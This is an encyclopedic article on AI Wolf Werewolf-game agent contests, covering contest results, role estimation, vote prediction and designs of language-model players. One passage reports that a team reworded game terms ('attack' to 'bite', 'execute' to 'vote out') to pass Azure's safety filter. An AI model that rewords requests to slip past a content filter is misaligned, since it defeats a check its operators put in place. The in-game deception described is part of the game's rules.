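| Tomato | 57.6% | 36.6% |
| Daisyo | 47.3% | 50.6% |
| Wasabi | 45.0% | 38.6% |

These games were private tests, not contest matches, and the results varied considerably, with Takeda's win rate in the larger village ranging from 48% to 60% between runs. Tomato's drop from second place to last is still large enough to suggest that skill in one village does not automatically carry over to the other.

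Tokushima University won the protocol division in 2021 with ICE and toku, which the results list as a joint entry. TOT from Yamagata University came second and KP22 from Kougakuin University third. The 15 finalists also included Tomato and Wasabi, both by independent entrants. Another finalist, OKAMI, came from Bar-Ilan University in Israel (ANAC, 2021), whereas all the 2019 finalists had come from Japanese institutions. Basket won the following year.

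The fifth international competition, in 2023, had a much larger final of roughly 360,000 games, half in the 5-player village and half in the 15-player village. About 244,000 qualifying games preceded it. Three of the 15 finalists withdrew, so the organisers filled their seats in the larger village with dummy agents. The table shows win rates for five of the remaining twelve, taken from AIWolf's published results.

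| Agent | Rank | Overall | Werewolf | Possessed | Villager | Seer | Medium | Bodyguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pronto | 1 | 63.8% | 60.9% | 43.1% | 69.0% | 68.4% | 70.2% | 64.7% |
| gotsumori | 2 | 58.2% | 46.3% | 42.6% | 65.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% | 58.6% |
| ddhb | 3 | 57.1% | 41.6% | 48.9% | 64.6% | 62.6% | 54.5% | 54.0% |
| cash | 6 | 52.9% | 39.3% | 41.5% | 58.8% | 60.6% | 59.8% | 60.3% |
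| Howls_02 | 12 | 48.2% | 36.4% | 32.7% | 55.6% | 54.8% | 46.8% | 56.8% |

As a werewolf, pronto won 60.9% of its games, while no other agent won more than 46.3%. Agents play the werewolf in a fifth of their games in either village, so pronto's advantage in that role accounts for about half of its overall lead over gotsumori. An agent could therefore get ahead by playing the werewolf well, as well as by detecting liars.

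All twelve agents still won more often as villagers than as werewolves. The lowest villager win rate, 54.8%, was above what random executions would give the village side in either village. All twelve also won more than 30% of their games both as the werewolf and as the possessed, whereas no agent had reached 30% on the werewolf side in the 2022 final. The comparison is loose, because a win rate depends on the opponents and the mix of villages as much as on the agent.

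The protocol division appears to have held its last competition in 2023. AIWolfDial's 2025 guide for entrants still mentioned the division as part of the contest, but no results have followed those of 2023.

### A protocol agent speaks English

One protocol agent, mille, returned in 2025 in the natural-language division, where it was the only one of the eight entries that did not use a language model. Katsuki Ohto had written it for the 2017 contest, which Fong places in Yokohama on 31 August and 1 September. Mille drew on code from cash, another team's agent. Kano and colleagues trace cash to a software repository belonging to Kei Harada, who also wrote the original version of the contest's Python library.

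Ohto kept the old rules for estimating roles and voting, and added translation to and from English. Translating mille's own messages into English was easier than interpreting other agents' messages, because each of mille's messages had a known meaning and needed only a suitable sentence. To interpret the others, mille compared each incoming sentence with a collection of template sentences based on typical protocol conversations, and gave it the meaning of the most similar template. If no template was similar enough, mille treated the sentence as a Skip.

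This took from several seconds to more than ten for each sentence. In the 13-player village, twelve other players might speak between two of mille's turns. At ten seconds per sentence, reading one sentence from each of them would take two minutes, twice the time limit for a reply. After a set amount of processing time, mille switched to a faster, simpler matching method.

Kano and colleagues report that mille also mistook many utterances for COMINGOUT (a role claim) or DIVINED (a report of a seer's check). Such mistakes are easy to make by comparing sentences, because Werewolf players constantly talk about claims and checks. For example, "I doubt that Aya is the seer" contains most of the words in "I am the seer" but doesn't claim a role. In the protocol division, an agent can't mistake other statements for claims, and mille's rules treat each claim as important evidence about players' roles.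 Because that evidence now included claims that nobody had made, mille's role estimates and votes worked less well than Ohto had hoped. Human readers ranked its speech last in the 5-player village.

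## Inferring roles and predicting votes

Mille's misread claims did so much damage because an agent uses role claims to revise its estimate of each player's role. In terms of probability, the agent considers every way the server could have assigned the roles and raises the probability of the assignments that best explain what the players have said and done.

### Two seers in a 5-player village

The server can assign the roles in a 5-player village in 60 ways. There are five choices for the seer, four for the possessed and three for the werewolf, and the remaining two players are villagers. Each player knows their own role, which rules out most of these assignments. Ben, a villager in the earlier example, has 24 left to consider, while the seer, the possessed and the werewolf have 12 each. A 15-player village has about 5.4 million possible assignments.

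Suppose that Aya and Daisuke both claim to be the seer and nobody else does. To learn anything from this, Ben needs to know how often players in each role make that claim. In this example, with invented rates, the seer always makes it, villagers never do, the possessed does three times in four and the werewolf does one time in four. One claimant must then be the seer and the other must be the possessed or the werewolf, which leaves eight of Ben's 24 possible role assignments.

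In four of the eight cases, the possessed falsely claims to be the seer and the werewolf keeps quiet, with probability 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16. In the other four, the werewolf makes the false claim and the possessed keeps quiet, with probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. All eight cases were equally likely at the start, so each of the first four is now nine times as likely as each of the others. Ben should be 90% sure that the false seer is the possessed, and he should look for the werewolf among the players who claimed nothing.

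Aya then reports that Ben is human, and Daisuke reports that Chika is the werewolf. This example assumes that a real seer checks a random player, and that a false one names a random player and is equally likely to clear or accuse them. If Daisuke is the real seer, Chika must be the werewolf, so three of the four assignments with Daisuke as seer drop out. The reports are equally likely under each of the five remaining assignments, so those assignments keep their relative weights.

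| Player | Chance of being the werewolf at the start | After the two claims | After the two reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya | 25% | 5% | 0% |
| Chika | 25% | 45% | 62% |
| Daisuke | 25% | 5% | 7% |
| Emi | 25% | 45% | 31% |

Ben now thinks there is a 69% chance that Aya is the real seer and Daisuke is lying. Chika is still his best guess for the werewolf, because Chika and Emi are equally suspicious if Daisuke is lying, and Chika is the werewolf if Daisuke is telling the truth. In the example Ben voted for Chika and lost, but on these assumptions his vote was the right one.

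Ben's conclusions depend on how often each role claims to be the seer and how often false seers accuse somebody. If the werewolf claimed to be the seer as often as the possessed does, all eight assignments would be equally likely, and Ben could learn nothing from the two claims about who the werewolf is. If false seers always accused somebody, Aya's report would prove that she was the real seer. The Jason agents' designers set these rates by hand, but most later work has tried to learn them from old games.

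### Learning from contest logs

The organisers publish logs of the finals, including every player's true role, so anyone can use them to train a role estimator. Shimizu and Hasebe (2022) trace how the methods developed in *A Study of Input Data Format for Role Estimation in Werewolf Game*. An early agent used a support vector machine, a standard classification method, to identify werewolves. Okawa and colleagues extended this to other roles with a simple neural network. Ishikawa and Watanabe report in *人狼知能エージェント同士の対戦における自プレイヤーの役職別の役職推定* that this network reached an accuracy of 71.9%. They improved accuracy in the 5-player village by training a separate estimator for each role the agent itself might hold, since a seer or a werewolf has information that a villager lacks.

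Saito, Mishina and Yamane (2019), in *Role estimation in Werewolf games using a selective desensitization neural network*, distinguished the six roles of the 15-player village with 69% accuracy. That is less impressive than it sounds, because eight of the 15 players are villagers, and a program that called everyone a villager would be right 53% of the time. A group at Yamagata University reports about 90% accuracy for most roles in its poster *人狼知能における役職推定*. That figure calls for the same caution, but the group's agent also came second in the second international contest and had the best win rate of any entry as a villager, a role that must rely entirely on inference.

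Shimizu and Hasebe studied what information an estimator should receive. They started from cndl, the agent that won the 2018 contest. One of cndl's models treated a player's messages and votes as a short document and used fastText, a program for sorting texts into categories, to label it with a role. The document left out what everyone else had said. Shimizu and Hasebe instead gave fastText the public record of the whole game up to each vote. They used 15,300 games from the 5-player village and 5,000 from the 15-player village, all from the 2018 final, and kept a fifth of each set for testing.

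Villagers became better at identifying players in other roles, by about 14 percentage points in the 5-player village and 25 in the 15-player village. The change made little difference for agents in other roles, except that they became much better at finding the bodyguard. Shimizu and Hasebe also tried training separate models according to how many players claimed to be the seer, which is how human players tend to reason. This added about five points in a few cases in the 5-player village but made estimates worse in the 15-player village, probably because each model had too few games to learn from. The training and test games came from the same final, so the estimator may have learned the habits of those finalists. Shimizu and Hasebe left tests on unfamiliar agents and in actual play for later.

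Kimura and Ito (2018), in *Improvement of Role Estimation using Machine Learning in werewolf AI*, replaced an existing agent's hand-written role estimates with learned ones and found that these were better only from the middle of the game onwards. They therefore built a combined agent that kept the old method for the opening.

More recent estimators need less data preparation. Tsukamoto, Ohmura and Katsurada (2020), in *Estimating Roles with Utterance Vectors in Werewolf Game*, represented each utterance as a compact list of numbers without losing accuracy. Inaba and Otsuki (2025), in *AI Werewolf gamelog generation using Transformer Decoder*, used a Transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. They removed from each log whatever one chosen player could not have known, added a list of the true roles at the end, and trained the network to continue such logs as if they were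 text. The network estimates roles by generating this list from an unfinished log. The method doesn't require anyone to choose which features of the game matter, and Inaba and Otsuki report high accuracy on logs from the protocol division's finals.

In *An Agent for Werewolf Game using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Fukuda and Anada connected their role estimator to a network that learns by trial and error which actions work best. The network takes in what other players have said to the agent and chooses the general direction of the reply.

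### Votes are easier to predict than roles

Players hide their roles but often announce their votes. Sun and Kaneko (2021), in *Prediction of Werewolf Players by Sentiment Analysis of Game Dialogue in Japanese*, tried to predict both from 397 games played by people on Werewolf BBS. To find werewolves, they measured how positive or negative players' remarks about each other were. The combination of suspects they rated most likely included at least one werewolf 48.3% of the time, against 40% for random guessing. To predict the first execution, they used the symbols players on the site write to mark their first and second choices for the vote. They named the right player in 76% of games, and in 77.8% after giving later statements more weight, while a random guess among more than ten players would be right less than 10% of the time.

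The gap is partly because the two tasks used different evidence, and the voting symbols are more direct. In the protocol division, VOTE messages give an agent similar evidence, though other players may not vote as they said they would. Takahashi and Otsuki's *Vote Prediction of AI Werewolf Using a Transformer* used the method of continuing a one-player log to predict other players' votes, again with high accuracy on contest games.

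### Khan and Aranha's forecaster

Khan and Aranha set the narrower goal of predicting whether each other player will vote against their agent at the end of the day. The agent uses daily counts of each player's friendly and hostile remarks, as well as the total length of the hostile ones in characters. The length probably adds little, because messages in the protocol language have fixed forms, so more messages nearly always means more characters. It is also unclear how the program measured length, since one sample record has a single hostile sentence of eight characters, and `Agent[01]` alone has nine.

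To collect data, Khan and Aranha had a very basic agent play 500 games against each of five others: Takeda, Wasabi, Viking, Daisyo and the organisers' Sample agent. Each record covered one day and included whether the opponent had voted against the basic agent. They then trained a separate random forest for each opponent on 70% of that opponent's records. A random forest is a set of decision trees trained on different random samples of the data, and its prediction is the one most of the trees make.

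For a new opponent, the agent combines the predictions of all five forests by weighted vote. Khan and Aranha set the weights with the remaining 30% of the records, pooled and mixed. Every forest starts with a weight of 1. For each record, the weight of each forest that predicts correctly increases by the fraction of the five that were wrong, and the other weights stay the same. A forest gains 4/5 if it alone is right but only 1/5 if four are right, so the rule gives the most credit for getting difficult cases right.

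The final weights were 26.39 for the Viking forest, 25.39 for Takeda, 24.79 for Sample, 22.20 for Wasabi and 15.39 for Daisyo. The three lightest forests total 62.38 and the two heaviest total 51.78, so any three outvote any two, and a simple majority vote would have produced the same predictions.

Khan and Aranha tested the forecaster on Tomato, an agent whose games it had not learned from. It was right 80.3% of the time with 10 trees per forest, and between 79.5% and 82.1% of the time with other numbers of trees, up to 100. These percentages all match whole numbers of correct answers out of 117, from 93 to 96, so the test set seems to have had only 117 cases. With so few cases, chance could move the result by about seven points in either direction.

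They also don't report how often Tomato voted against the agent. If Tomato had chosen at random among the four other players in a full 5-player village, always predicting "no" would have been right 75% of the time, and an accuracy of 80% would be only a small improvement. The improvement would be large if Tomato voted against the agent about half the time.

In play, the agent voted for a player it predicted would vote against it. If it predicted no such vote, it voted for the player who had said the most hostile things about it. It won 45.3% of 300 games in the 5-player village, 20 percentage points behind Takeda, and 50.6% of 150 games in the 15-player village, two points behind Takeda and level with Daisyo.

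Khan and Aranha attribute the better result in the larger village to longer discussions, which give the forecaster more data. That is plausible, but they did not measure the forecaster's accuracy separately in the two villages. They also did not test a version of the agent that chose its votes by hostile remarks alone, so we cannot tell how much the forecasts contributed.

### Why a good forecast may not win games

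Chika could have predicted all three votes against her in the example and still lost, since she and Aya had only two votes. An agent's own vote matters only when the result is close; otherwise, the agent has to change another player's mind. Khan and Aranha suggest using the forecast to persuade a hostile player or to turn others against that player, but their agent made its forecast at the end of the day and used it only to choose its own vote. Okada and Otsuki (2024), in *Analysis of Voting Tactics of Agents Participating in The AIWolf Competition*, argue that contest agents cannot yet cooperate through persuasion. This would require an agent to work out how the others decide, which is harder when they use machine learning.

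A player who votes against an agent may be on its side. In a 5-player village, a villager has two allies among the other four players, and both may honestly suspect it. If the villager votes against them in return, it helps the werewolf. The werewolf has three opponents among the other four players, so a forecast of who will vote against it is a much better guide to whom it should remove. Khan and Aranha's strategy does not distinguish between these roles.

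Agents' forecasts can also undermine one another. Tamai found that in the three-player game, the same strategies recur at regular intervals as players repeatedly anticipate each other's votes. Predicting one step further ahead therefore does not necessarily bring an agent closer to a best vote.

A vote forecast may be more useful when it informs a specific decision. In *AIWolf Agent Using DNN to Predict Voting Behavior of Others*, Otsuki and Ebe (2023) trained a four-layer network to predict whether players would vote as they had declared. Their seer and werewolf agents used the prediction when they were in danger of execution. According to the Japanese abstract, these agents try to save themselves even if it harms an ally, because losing either role badly hurts its side.

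An agent can also estimate its chance of winning directly, without the forecast. *Playing the Werewolf game with artificial intelligence for language understanding* (2023) describes Deep Wolf, an agent that does this in the 5-player village. Its developers trained a network on 32 games between people, half of them won by the village side. They made a separate log for each of the five players' viewpoints and renumbered the other four players in all 24 possible ways, which gave 3,840 logs. This approach estimates what the agent needs to know, but the training data still came from only 32 different conversations.

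### Inference with language models

A language model can judge the roles from the conversation without a separate estimator. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models revise such judgements, using 40 configurations of open-weight models, which anyone can download, and 1,224 suspicions and accusations from seven-player games. Each model took the position of a surviving player on the village side. It rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (surely village side) to +3 (surely werewolf side), then read the accuser's message and reported how far its beliefs had shifted.

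Before the message, models rated true werewolves as more suspicious than true villagers, by 0.80 points for the smallest models and about 1.3 points for those with more than 10 billion parameters. A direct accusation made the models more suspicious of the accused and, on average, less suspicious of the accuser. When they already trusted the accuser, their suspicion of the accused rose by 0.94 points if the accuser was on the village side and 0.96 points if on the werewolf side.

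Yang and colleagues regard this as a failure to consider that a trusted player may be lying. The near-equality is weak evidence for that, because an observer who trusts two players equally has no obvious reason to treat their accusations differently. The reactions to distrusted accusers are stronger evidence. When a werewolf-side player they already distrusted accused someone, models with up to 4 billion parameters still became 0.30 points more suspicious of the accused. Models with at least 30 billion became 0.12 points less suspicious of the accused and more suspicious of the accuser. The tests did not include proprietary models such as GPT or Gemini, which many AIWolfDial teams use.

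Watanabe and Kano (2024), in *Werewolf Game Agent by Generative AI Incorporating Logical Information Between Players*, moved part of the reasoning outside the language model. Their agent first has GPT-4 list the role claims in the conversation, with the number of the utterance that contains each one. The agent discards a claim if the number is missing or the quoted words don't match the original utterance, which guards against imaginary claims like those that misled mille.

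A conventional program then applies the rules of the game. If two players claim to be the seer, it records that there can be only one. For each claimant, it lists the roles the other players could have if that claimant were the real seer. It also lists players who cannot be the werewolf, such as anyone whose execution did not end a 5-player game. The agent adds these conclusions to the instructions GPT-4 uses to write the next utterance.

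This is Ben's calculation without the probabilities. The program eliminates impossible assignments, and the language model estimates which of the others are likely. The program makes fewer assumptions about behaviour than the worked example, and allows for a villager who falsely claims to be the seer.

To test the method, Watanabe and Kano took the logs of two games and regenerated one agent's utterances in each, with and without the logical information. Three students who knew Werewolf compared the pairs and judged the reasoning better when the agent had the information. Both versions responded to the same conversation, so the comparison is fair, but it is very small and does not show whether the agent would win more often. In a later paper, *プレイヤー間の論理的情報を与えたLLMによる人狼ゲーム対話エージェントの構築*, they report that the logical information also made the agent's inferences more accurate.

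Character-Lab, a Thai team's entry in 2025, keeps probabilities for each player's hidden role. Kano and colleagues describe three modules around GPT-5 mini. One updates these probabilities from accusations, defences, seers' reports and votes, another tracks trust, suspicion and alliances between players, and a third writes the agent's speech. A central manager keeps what the agent says in line with its strategy. Kano and colleagues do not explain how an accusation changes a probability, or compare the agent with a version that lacks the probability module. Character-Lab had the lowest win rate of the eight teams in the 5-player village, at 35.1%, which could be due to poor estimates or to poor use of good ones.

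The same division of labour has worked better in Avalon, a related game of hidden roles. In *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues found that the largest reasoning models played it well but needed a lot of computation during the game. Smaller models trained to imitate them were fast enough for real-time play but did much worse. Rahimirad and colleagues therefore used a separate probabilistic model to track beliefs, and the language model only to understand and produce speech. Their agent was competitive with much larger models and beat human players.

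## How a language model is made into a Werewolf player

In the natural-language division, an agent has to work out the roles, talk like a particular person, remember what it has said and answer the server in time. A language model takes in a text, called a prompt, and writes a continuation. It keeps nothing from one request to the next, so a program around the model has to supply the rules, the agent's role, the conversation so far and any plans. The program also has to decide what to do with each answer.

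### What the server sends and accepts

At the start of each 2025 game, the server picked a portrait for every player from a set drawn by the manga artist Masakazu Ishiguro. OpenAI's GPT-4o then generated a profile with a first name, age, gender and personality. The server instructed it to leave out anything related to Werewolf, so the profile gave no clue to the player's role. The AIWolf Contest rules give the example of Minato, a gentle and slightly airheaded boy of ten who finds it hard to assert himself. If Minato is the werewolf, his agent has to persuade the others how to vote while sounding like a child who avoids arguments.

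The limit of 125 characters left room for about 25 English words. The server cut off anything past that, so an agent that put its request for votes at the end of a long explanation could lose the request. An agent got a limit of 250 characters only if it began its remark with "@" and a player's name. The player addressed was expected to reply, but Kano and colleagues found that many such remarks in the 2025 games went unanswered.

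The rules also banned commas. For a vote, a seer's check or an attack, the agent had to send one name and nothing else. The server ignored any action that took more than a minute.

### One turn, step by step

In 2024 mille was a very simple language-model player. Its prompt gave the agent's number and role, quoted the last two utterances and ended with "Then you say", and a small model wrote the rest. The model therefore could not take account of a role claim made three utterances earlier. Raters gave its English games an average of 1.7 out of 5, the lowest of the five teams, according to Kano and colleagues.

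Most teams divide a turn into several requests to the model. The details differ, but Emi, the werewolf in the 5-player example, illustrates a typical design. On Day 1, after Daisuke has accused Chika, the server asks Emi for an utterance. Her program first has the model summarise who has claimed what and who suspects whom. In the second request, the model updates Emi's private notes: Chika is human, so Daisuke is lying and is probably the possessed, and nobody suspects Emi yet. In the third, it chooses a strategy, such as supporting Daisuke without seeming eager. The fourth prompt contains this strategy, Emi's profile and the length limit, and the model writes "@Ben Daisuke sounds sure about Chika. I will vote with him. Will you?"

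The program sends only this last text to the server, because the notes would give Emi away. All four requests have to finish within the minute. When the day ends, the server requests a vote, and the program queries the model again and sends back "Chika".

The model produces its speech and its vote separately, so the two may not match. Kano and colleagues found such mismatches in the 2024 games. Prompts can also leave out something a human player would take for granted. In 2025, some agents remarked that it was quiet when no one had yet had a turn to speak that day, perhaps because their prompts didn't explain why the conversation was still empty.

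### Forgetting and contradiction

狩野 and colleagues reproduce part of a game from the winter 2024 contest in which three players had reached Day 2. The seer and a villager kept urging everyone to vote for a player who had been executed the day before. Only the werewolf pointed this out, and it used the execution to cast suspicion on the villager. The villager made this mistake even though its prompt included a list of survivors.

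The werewolf in that game was UEC-IL, an agent from the University of Electro-Communications. *Enhancing Consistency of Werewolf AI through Dialogue Summarization and Persona Information* (Tanaka, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) describes its design. The agent's team wrote the paper for the 2024 contest and posted it as a preprint in March 2026. At the end of each day, a language model summarises every player's claims, suspicions, reasons and contradictions. The next day's prompt contains this summary and the new day's full conversation. This uses fewer tokens than repeating the whole record, and leaves out greetings and repetition that might distract the model.

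To keep the agent's voice consistent, Tanaka and colleagues wrote three characters by hand, each with sample lines. The agent spoke as the king of a country called Delcadar when it was a villager or the seer, as a cheerful 17-year-old footballer when it was the werewolf, and as a lonely schoolboy with a stammer when it was the possessed. The voices were distinct, but because each was tied to a role, anyone who had seen one game could have recognised the werewolf in the next from its greeting. The profiles that the server supplied in 2025 were unrelated to roles, which removed this clue.

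Tanaka and colleagues tested the design by examining the log of one self-play game. Each agent kept its way of speaking throughout, and every player voted as it had announced. As evidence that the summaries worked, the paper cites a villager on Day 2 who remembered that Agent 1 had claimed to be the seer and asked for its latest result. But Agent 1 was the possessed. It had accused the real seer of being the werewolf, and the village had executed the real seer. The game had continued, which proved the accusation false, yet the villager did not conclude that Agent 1 had lied about being the seer.

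The same log has smaller lapses. The real seer voted against a player for being silent, although that player had just asked it a direct question. Three of the five players spoke as the king, because the villagers and the seer shared that character. One game can show that a design is able to keep a character consistent, but not how often it does so or whether the summaries were responsible.

CanisLupus, which Yu Sugawara of the Japanese company GREE Holdings built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, keeps a "play memo". Unlike a summary of what the other players have said, the memo records the agent's own inferences and plans. The model rewrites it every turn, starting from the previous version. This should help the agent follow a plan over several turns, though a wrong conclusion can also persist from one memo to the next. Two other components shape the agent's speech. At the start of the game, one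 turns the server's profile into detailed instructions for the character. The other suggests topics, partly at random and partly based on the stage of the game, so that the conversation does not stall.

An earlier version of CanisLupus used the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash to write each line, then a second request to put the line in character. That version won 49.7% of its 147 games in the winter 2024 contest. The 2025 version won 67.1% of its 73 games in the 5-player village, the best win rate in that category. The memo may have helped, but the model, the opponents and the language of the games also changed.

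### Planning before speaking

A language model that has to plan and write a lively sentence in one step may produce a good sentence with no plan behind it. Sunamelli, an entry from the Japanese company TOPPAN Holdings, therefore used two modules. The strategy module used the conversation, the agent's role and its instructions to work out what the agent should try to achieve. The conversation module turned this strategy into speech. The team withheld the conversation from this second module to stop it from repeating earlier lines. As a result, the agent could not reply properly to a joke or question that the strategy left out.

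The team compared several OpenAI models for tasks such as introductions and voting. In a spring tournament, it used o4-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering, for strategy and GPT-4.1 for conversation. In the summer, it used GPT-4.1 for both. The team accessed the models through Microsoft's Azure service and had to change the game's vocabulary to pass the service's safety filter, replacing "attack" with "bite" and "execute" with "vote out".

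CamelliaDragons, from Aichi Prefectural University, used a similar separation and added a summary. One GPT-4o module condensed the conversation, another made medium- and long-term plans, and a third worked out how someone of the given age and gender would speak. In the 13-player village, human readers ranked sunamelli's three copies near the top for natural wording and CamelliaDragons last. Because the two agents had similar designs, this large gap suggests that the prompts inside the modules matter at least as much as the division into modules.

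GPTaku's 2024 version reversed the order, writing a line for every available strategy and then asking ChatGPT to choose the best. Honda's entry that year, HondaNLP, gave each role a standing instruction. It told the seer to press any werewolf it found to confess. In practice games among five copies of the agent, no werewolf ever confessed, and the demand tended to make the others suspect the seer. The copies also kept opening their lines with phrases like "Everyone, listen", so the team told the model to avoid the word "everyone".

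### Rules to correct the model's judgement

All these designs still rely on the model to detect important events and respond sensibly. That is risky, because Yang and colleagues found that models readily accept accusations from trusted players. *An Implementation of Werewolf Agent That does not Truly Trust LLMs* (Sato, Ozaki and Yokoyama, 2024) adds hand-written rules that can override the model.

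Their agent sends a GPT model one request to write a possible next line and another to extract, in a fixed format, facts from the conversation such as who claims to have checked whom, with what result, and who intends to vote for whom. The rules check these facts for 14 situations. If one applies, the agent can send a prepared sentence instead of the model's line.

One rule applies when the agent is a werewolf and the only player claiming to be the seer has just exposed it. Without the rule, the model simply denied the accusation and asked to be believed. The rule instead has the agent use a prepared sentence, which claims that it is the real seer and has found its accuser to be a werewolf. This at least gives the village two stories to choose between. Another rule makes the agent stop talking once all the other players have shown how they will vote. If someone has not, the agent asks them.

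Ten people in their twenties, mostly from the researchers' laboratories, rated lines from the agent and the unaided model on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which was which. There were five test cases for individuality, naturalness and interest, two for deceiving and three for closing the discussion.

| Version | Individuality | Naturalness | Interest | Deceiving | Closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
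| Model alone | 2.52 | 4.28 | 2.46 | 1.95 | 2.90 |
| Rules choose prepared sentences | 4.54 | 3.60 | 3.72 | 4.00 | 3.90 |
| Rules instruct the model | 4.30 | 3.76 | 3.42 | 4.15 | 3.73 |

The rules doubled the score for deceiving, though this result comes from only two situations. The gain in individuality came from prompts for characters such as a princess and a small child, and the child's broken grammar helped lower the score for naturalness. The agent still contradicted itself about once every five games. Sato and colleagues think its own earlier statements got lost in the long conversation and other players' words influenced it too much. They also expect the method to work only in small villages, because the number of situations that need rules grows quickly with village size.

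The last row of the table comes from the same researchers' follow-up paper, *戦略的発話の多様な生成を目指した人狼エージェントの構築* (2025). Prepared sentences did not respond to what others had just said, and an agent that used identical words in game after game would reveal its role. In the new version, the rules give the model an instruction and the model generates the wording. On its fourth turn, for example, the agent protests its innocence if at least two players suspect it, and otherwise asks the others how they will vote.

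This makes the speech more varied, but the model may not follow the instruction, whereas a prepared sentence always comes out as written. The follow-up again used ten raters. Its scores for the two older versions match the 2024 scores to the second decimal, so the researchers probably reused them. The difference between 4.00 and 4.15 for deceiving is too small to mean much.

Neither paper tested whether the rules help an agent win games. The team's contest entry, satozaki, already instructed its model this way in September 2024, when it won 60% of its 40 Japanese games. That winter it won 44% of 154 games, the lowest rate of the seven teams.

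### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Some designers also want the agent to have explicit reasons for its actions, so they use the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, which the Jason agents in the protocol division also followed. A belief is what the agent takes to be true, a desire is what it wants, and an intention is what it has decided to do.

*Verification of Reasoning Ability using BDI Logic and Large Language Model in AIWolf* (Gondo, Sakaji and Noda, 2024) uses GPT-4 to translate the conversation into formal logic. Suppose Moritz tells the others that he is the real seer and that Thomas, who also claims the role, must be on the werewolf side. The translation is "Moritz believes that if Moritz is the seer and Thomas says that Thomas is the seer, then Thomas is a werewolf or the possessed." The agent plans its next action from a list of such formulas, without the original wording, and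 another request translates the plan back into ordinary language. The agent also bases its votes on the formulas.

Gondo and colleagues tested this on villagers, who have no special information. In one experiment, each type of villager played 100 games against a mixed group of agents. Two versions of the logic agent won 51 and 59 games, while plain GPT-4 won 66 and the older GPT-3.5 won 65. The sentences generated from the logic sounded unnatural, and Gondo and colleagues think this made other players suspicious.

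In another experiment, a logic villager played 100 games with GPT-4 in the other four roles, including the second villager. The two villagers were on the same side, so they were compared by their votes. The logic agent cast 29 of its 143 votes against the werewolf (20%), and the GPT-4 villager cast 16 of 133 (12%). Gondo and colleagues conclude that the logic agent reasoned better.

The logic agent did better than GPT-4, but both did worse than chance. On Day 1, a villager who votes at random among the four other players picks the werewolf 25% of the time. The logic agent picked the werewolf in 11 of 100 games and GPT-4 in eight. On Day 2, when a random vote would be right half the time, the logic agent was right 18 times out of 43 and GPT-4 eight times out of 33. Both voted for the possessed more often than for any other role (43% of the logic agent's votes and 45% of GPT-4's). The possessed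 attracted attention because it had instructions to pose as the seer. In the previous section, Ben avoids this mistake by treating a false seer as probably the possessed and looking for the werewolf among the quieter players. This requires knowing how players in each role behave, which translating the conversation into logic does not provide.

In *Intent-driven AIWolf Agents with Hierarchical BDI Model and Personality*, Harada and Kano (2025) use the same three ideas to give an agent a personality that affects its decisions as well as its tone. An upper layer holds the personality and long-term aims. Each turn, in a lower layer, the agent records how credible and likeable each player seems, chooses a recent remark to answer, and forms a small aim and then an intention for its next line.

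The upper layer turns the server's profile into numbers. GPT-4o rates the character from 0 to 1 on eight traits from the Myers-Briggs personality test, such as extroversion and thinking. Fixed formulas convert these into nine types from the Enneagram, another popular personality scheme, and then into 24 tendencies. Two of the formulas are:

achiever = 0.4 × extroversion + 0.4 × thinking + 0.2 × judging

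aggressive behaviour = 0.4 × extroversion + 0.6 × achiever

Together they make aggressiveness equal to 0.64 × extroversion + 0.24 × thinking + 0.12 × judging. If the model rated shy Minato at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, his aggressiveness would be about 0.24. The Enneagram step adds no information about the character, since every tendency is still a weighted sum of the original eight ratings. Harada and Kano use both schemes only to turn a description into consistent behaviour, and do not rely on either as psychology.

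The numbers also affect whom the agent believes. A model scores each remark for logic, detail, depth and clarity, and the personality determines how much each score counts. Two agents can therefore trust the same accusation to different degrees.

To test this agent, Harada and Kano ran three copies of it and three of a simpler agent that used a single prompt for each decision, all with GPT-4o. Each copy played ten games, but with five players per game, there were only 12 separate games in total. The new agents won 16 times out of 30 and the simpler ones 17, although Harada and Kano mention improved win rates in their introduction. They attribute the halving of the werewolf's win rate to the passivity of introverted characters, but the rate fell only from two wins in six to one in six.

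GPT-5 then ranked the players in each game from 1 (best) to 5 on their speech and consistency. The new agents averaged 2.77 and the simple ones 3.23, which the paper presents as a 14.1% improvement in human-likeness. But luck could explain the result, because there were so few games and the three identical copies of the simple agent ranged from 2.34 to 3.72, a spread about three times as large as the difference between the designs.

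Harada's contest entry, yharada, is no better a test of the published design, because the agent that played in 2025 was different, as Kano and colleagues point out. It used GPT-4o with a file of personality numbers that influenced how it spoke and whom it trusted, but their description includes no separate layers for long-term strategy and turn-by-turn tactics. It won 46% of its 74 games, and human readers ranked its wording the most natural in the 5-player village.

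## False claims and hidden roles

The standard lie in AI Wolf is to pose as the seer, which also requires inventing a result for a check that never took place. In Gondo and colleagues' experiments, the possessed drew more than two fifths of the villagers' votes because it was prompted to make this claim. Villagers sometimes make it too, to protect the real seer. The least conspicuous way to deceive is to say nothing about one's role.

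### Posing as the seer

A player who falsely claims to be the seer helps the werewolf side whenever the villagers stop trusting the real seer, even if they do not believe the false claim. The possessed usually makes this claim, because its elimination hurts the werewolf side less than a werewolf's would.

The real seer knows at once that any rival is lying, and so does a villager whom the rival calls a werewolf. In a 5-player village, the others usually find out only when the accused dies, as Ben did after Chika's execution.

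A claim can also come too early to be useful. In a log that Tanaka and colleagues use to illustrate their prompts, two players claimed to be the seer on Day 0, and another player urged both to provide evidence. Neither could have had any, because the seer first checks a player that night.

### Inventing a result

When the possessed accuses a player at random, it accuses the werewolf, its ally, one time in four. Calling a random player human carries the same immediate danger if the village acts on the claim, although it looks safer. Suppose the villagers trust the possessed, spare both it and the player it cleared, and vote at random among the other three. The werewolf is one of those three with probability 3/4, and the vote then finds it with probability 1/3, so the village votes out the werewolf in one game in four.

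From a false accusation, the werewolf can recognize the possessed as an ally, as Emi did with Daisuke. If the possessed correctly calls a villager human, the werewolf learns nothing and may kill its ally as a suspected seer. An accusation is therefore more useful to the werewolf side, but it is also easier for the village to disprove.

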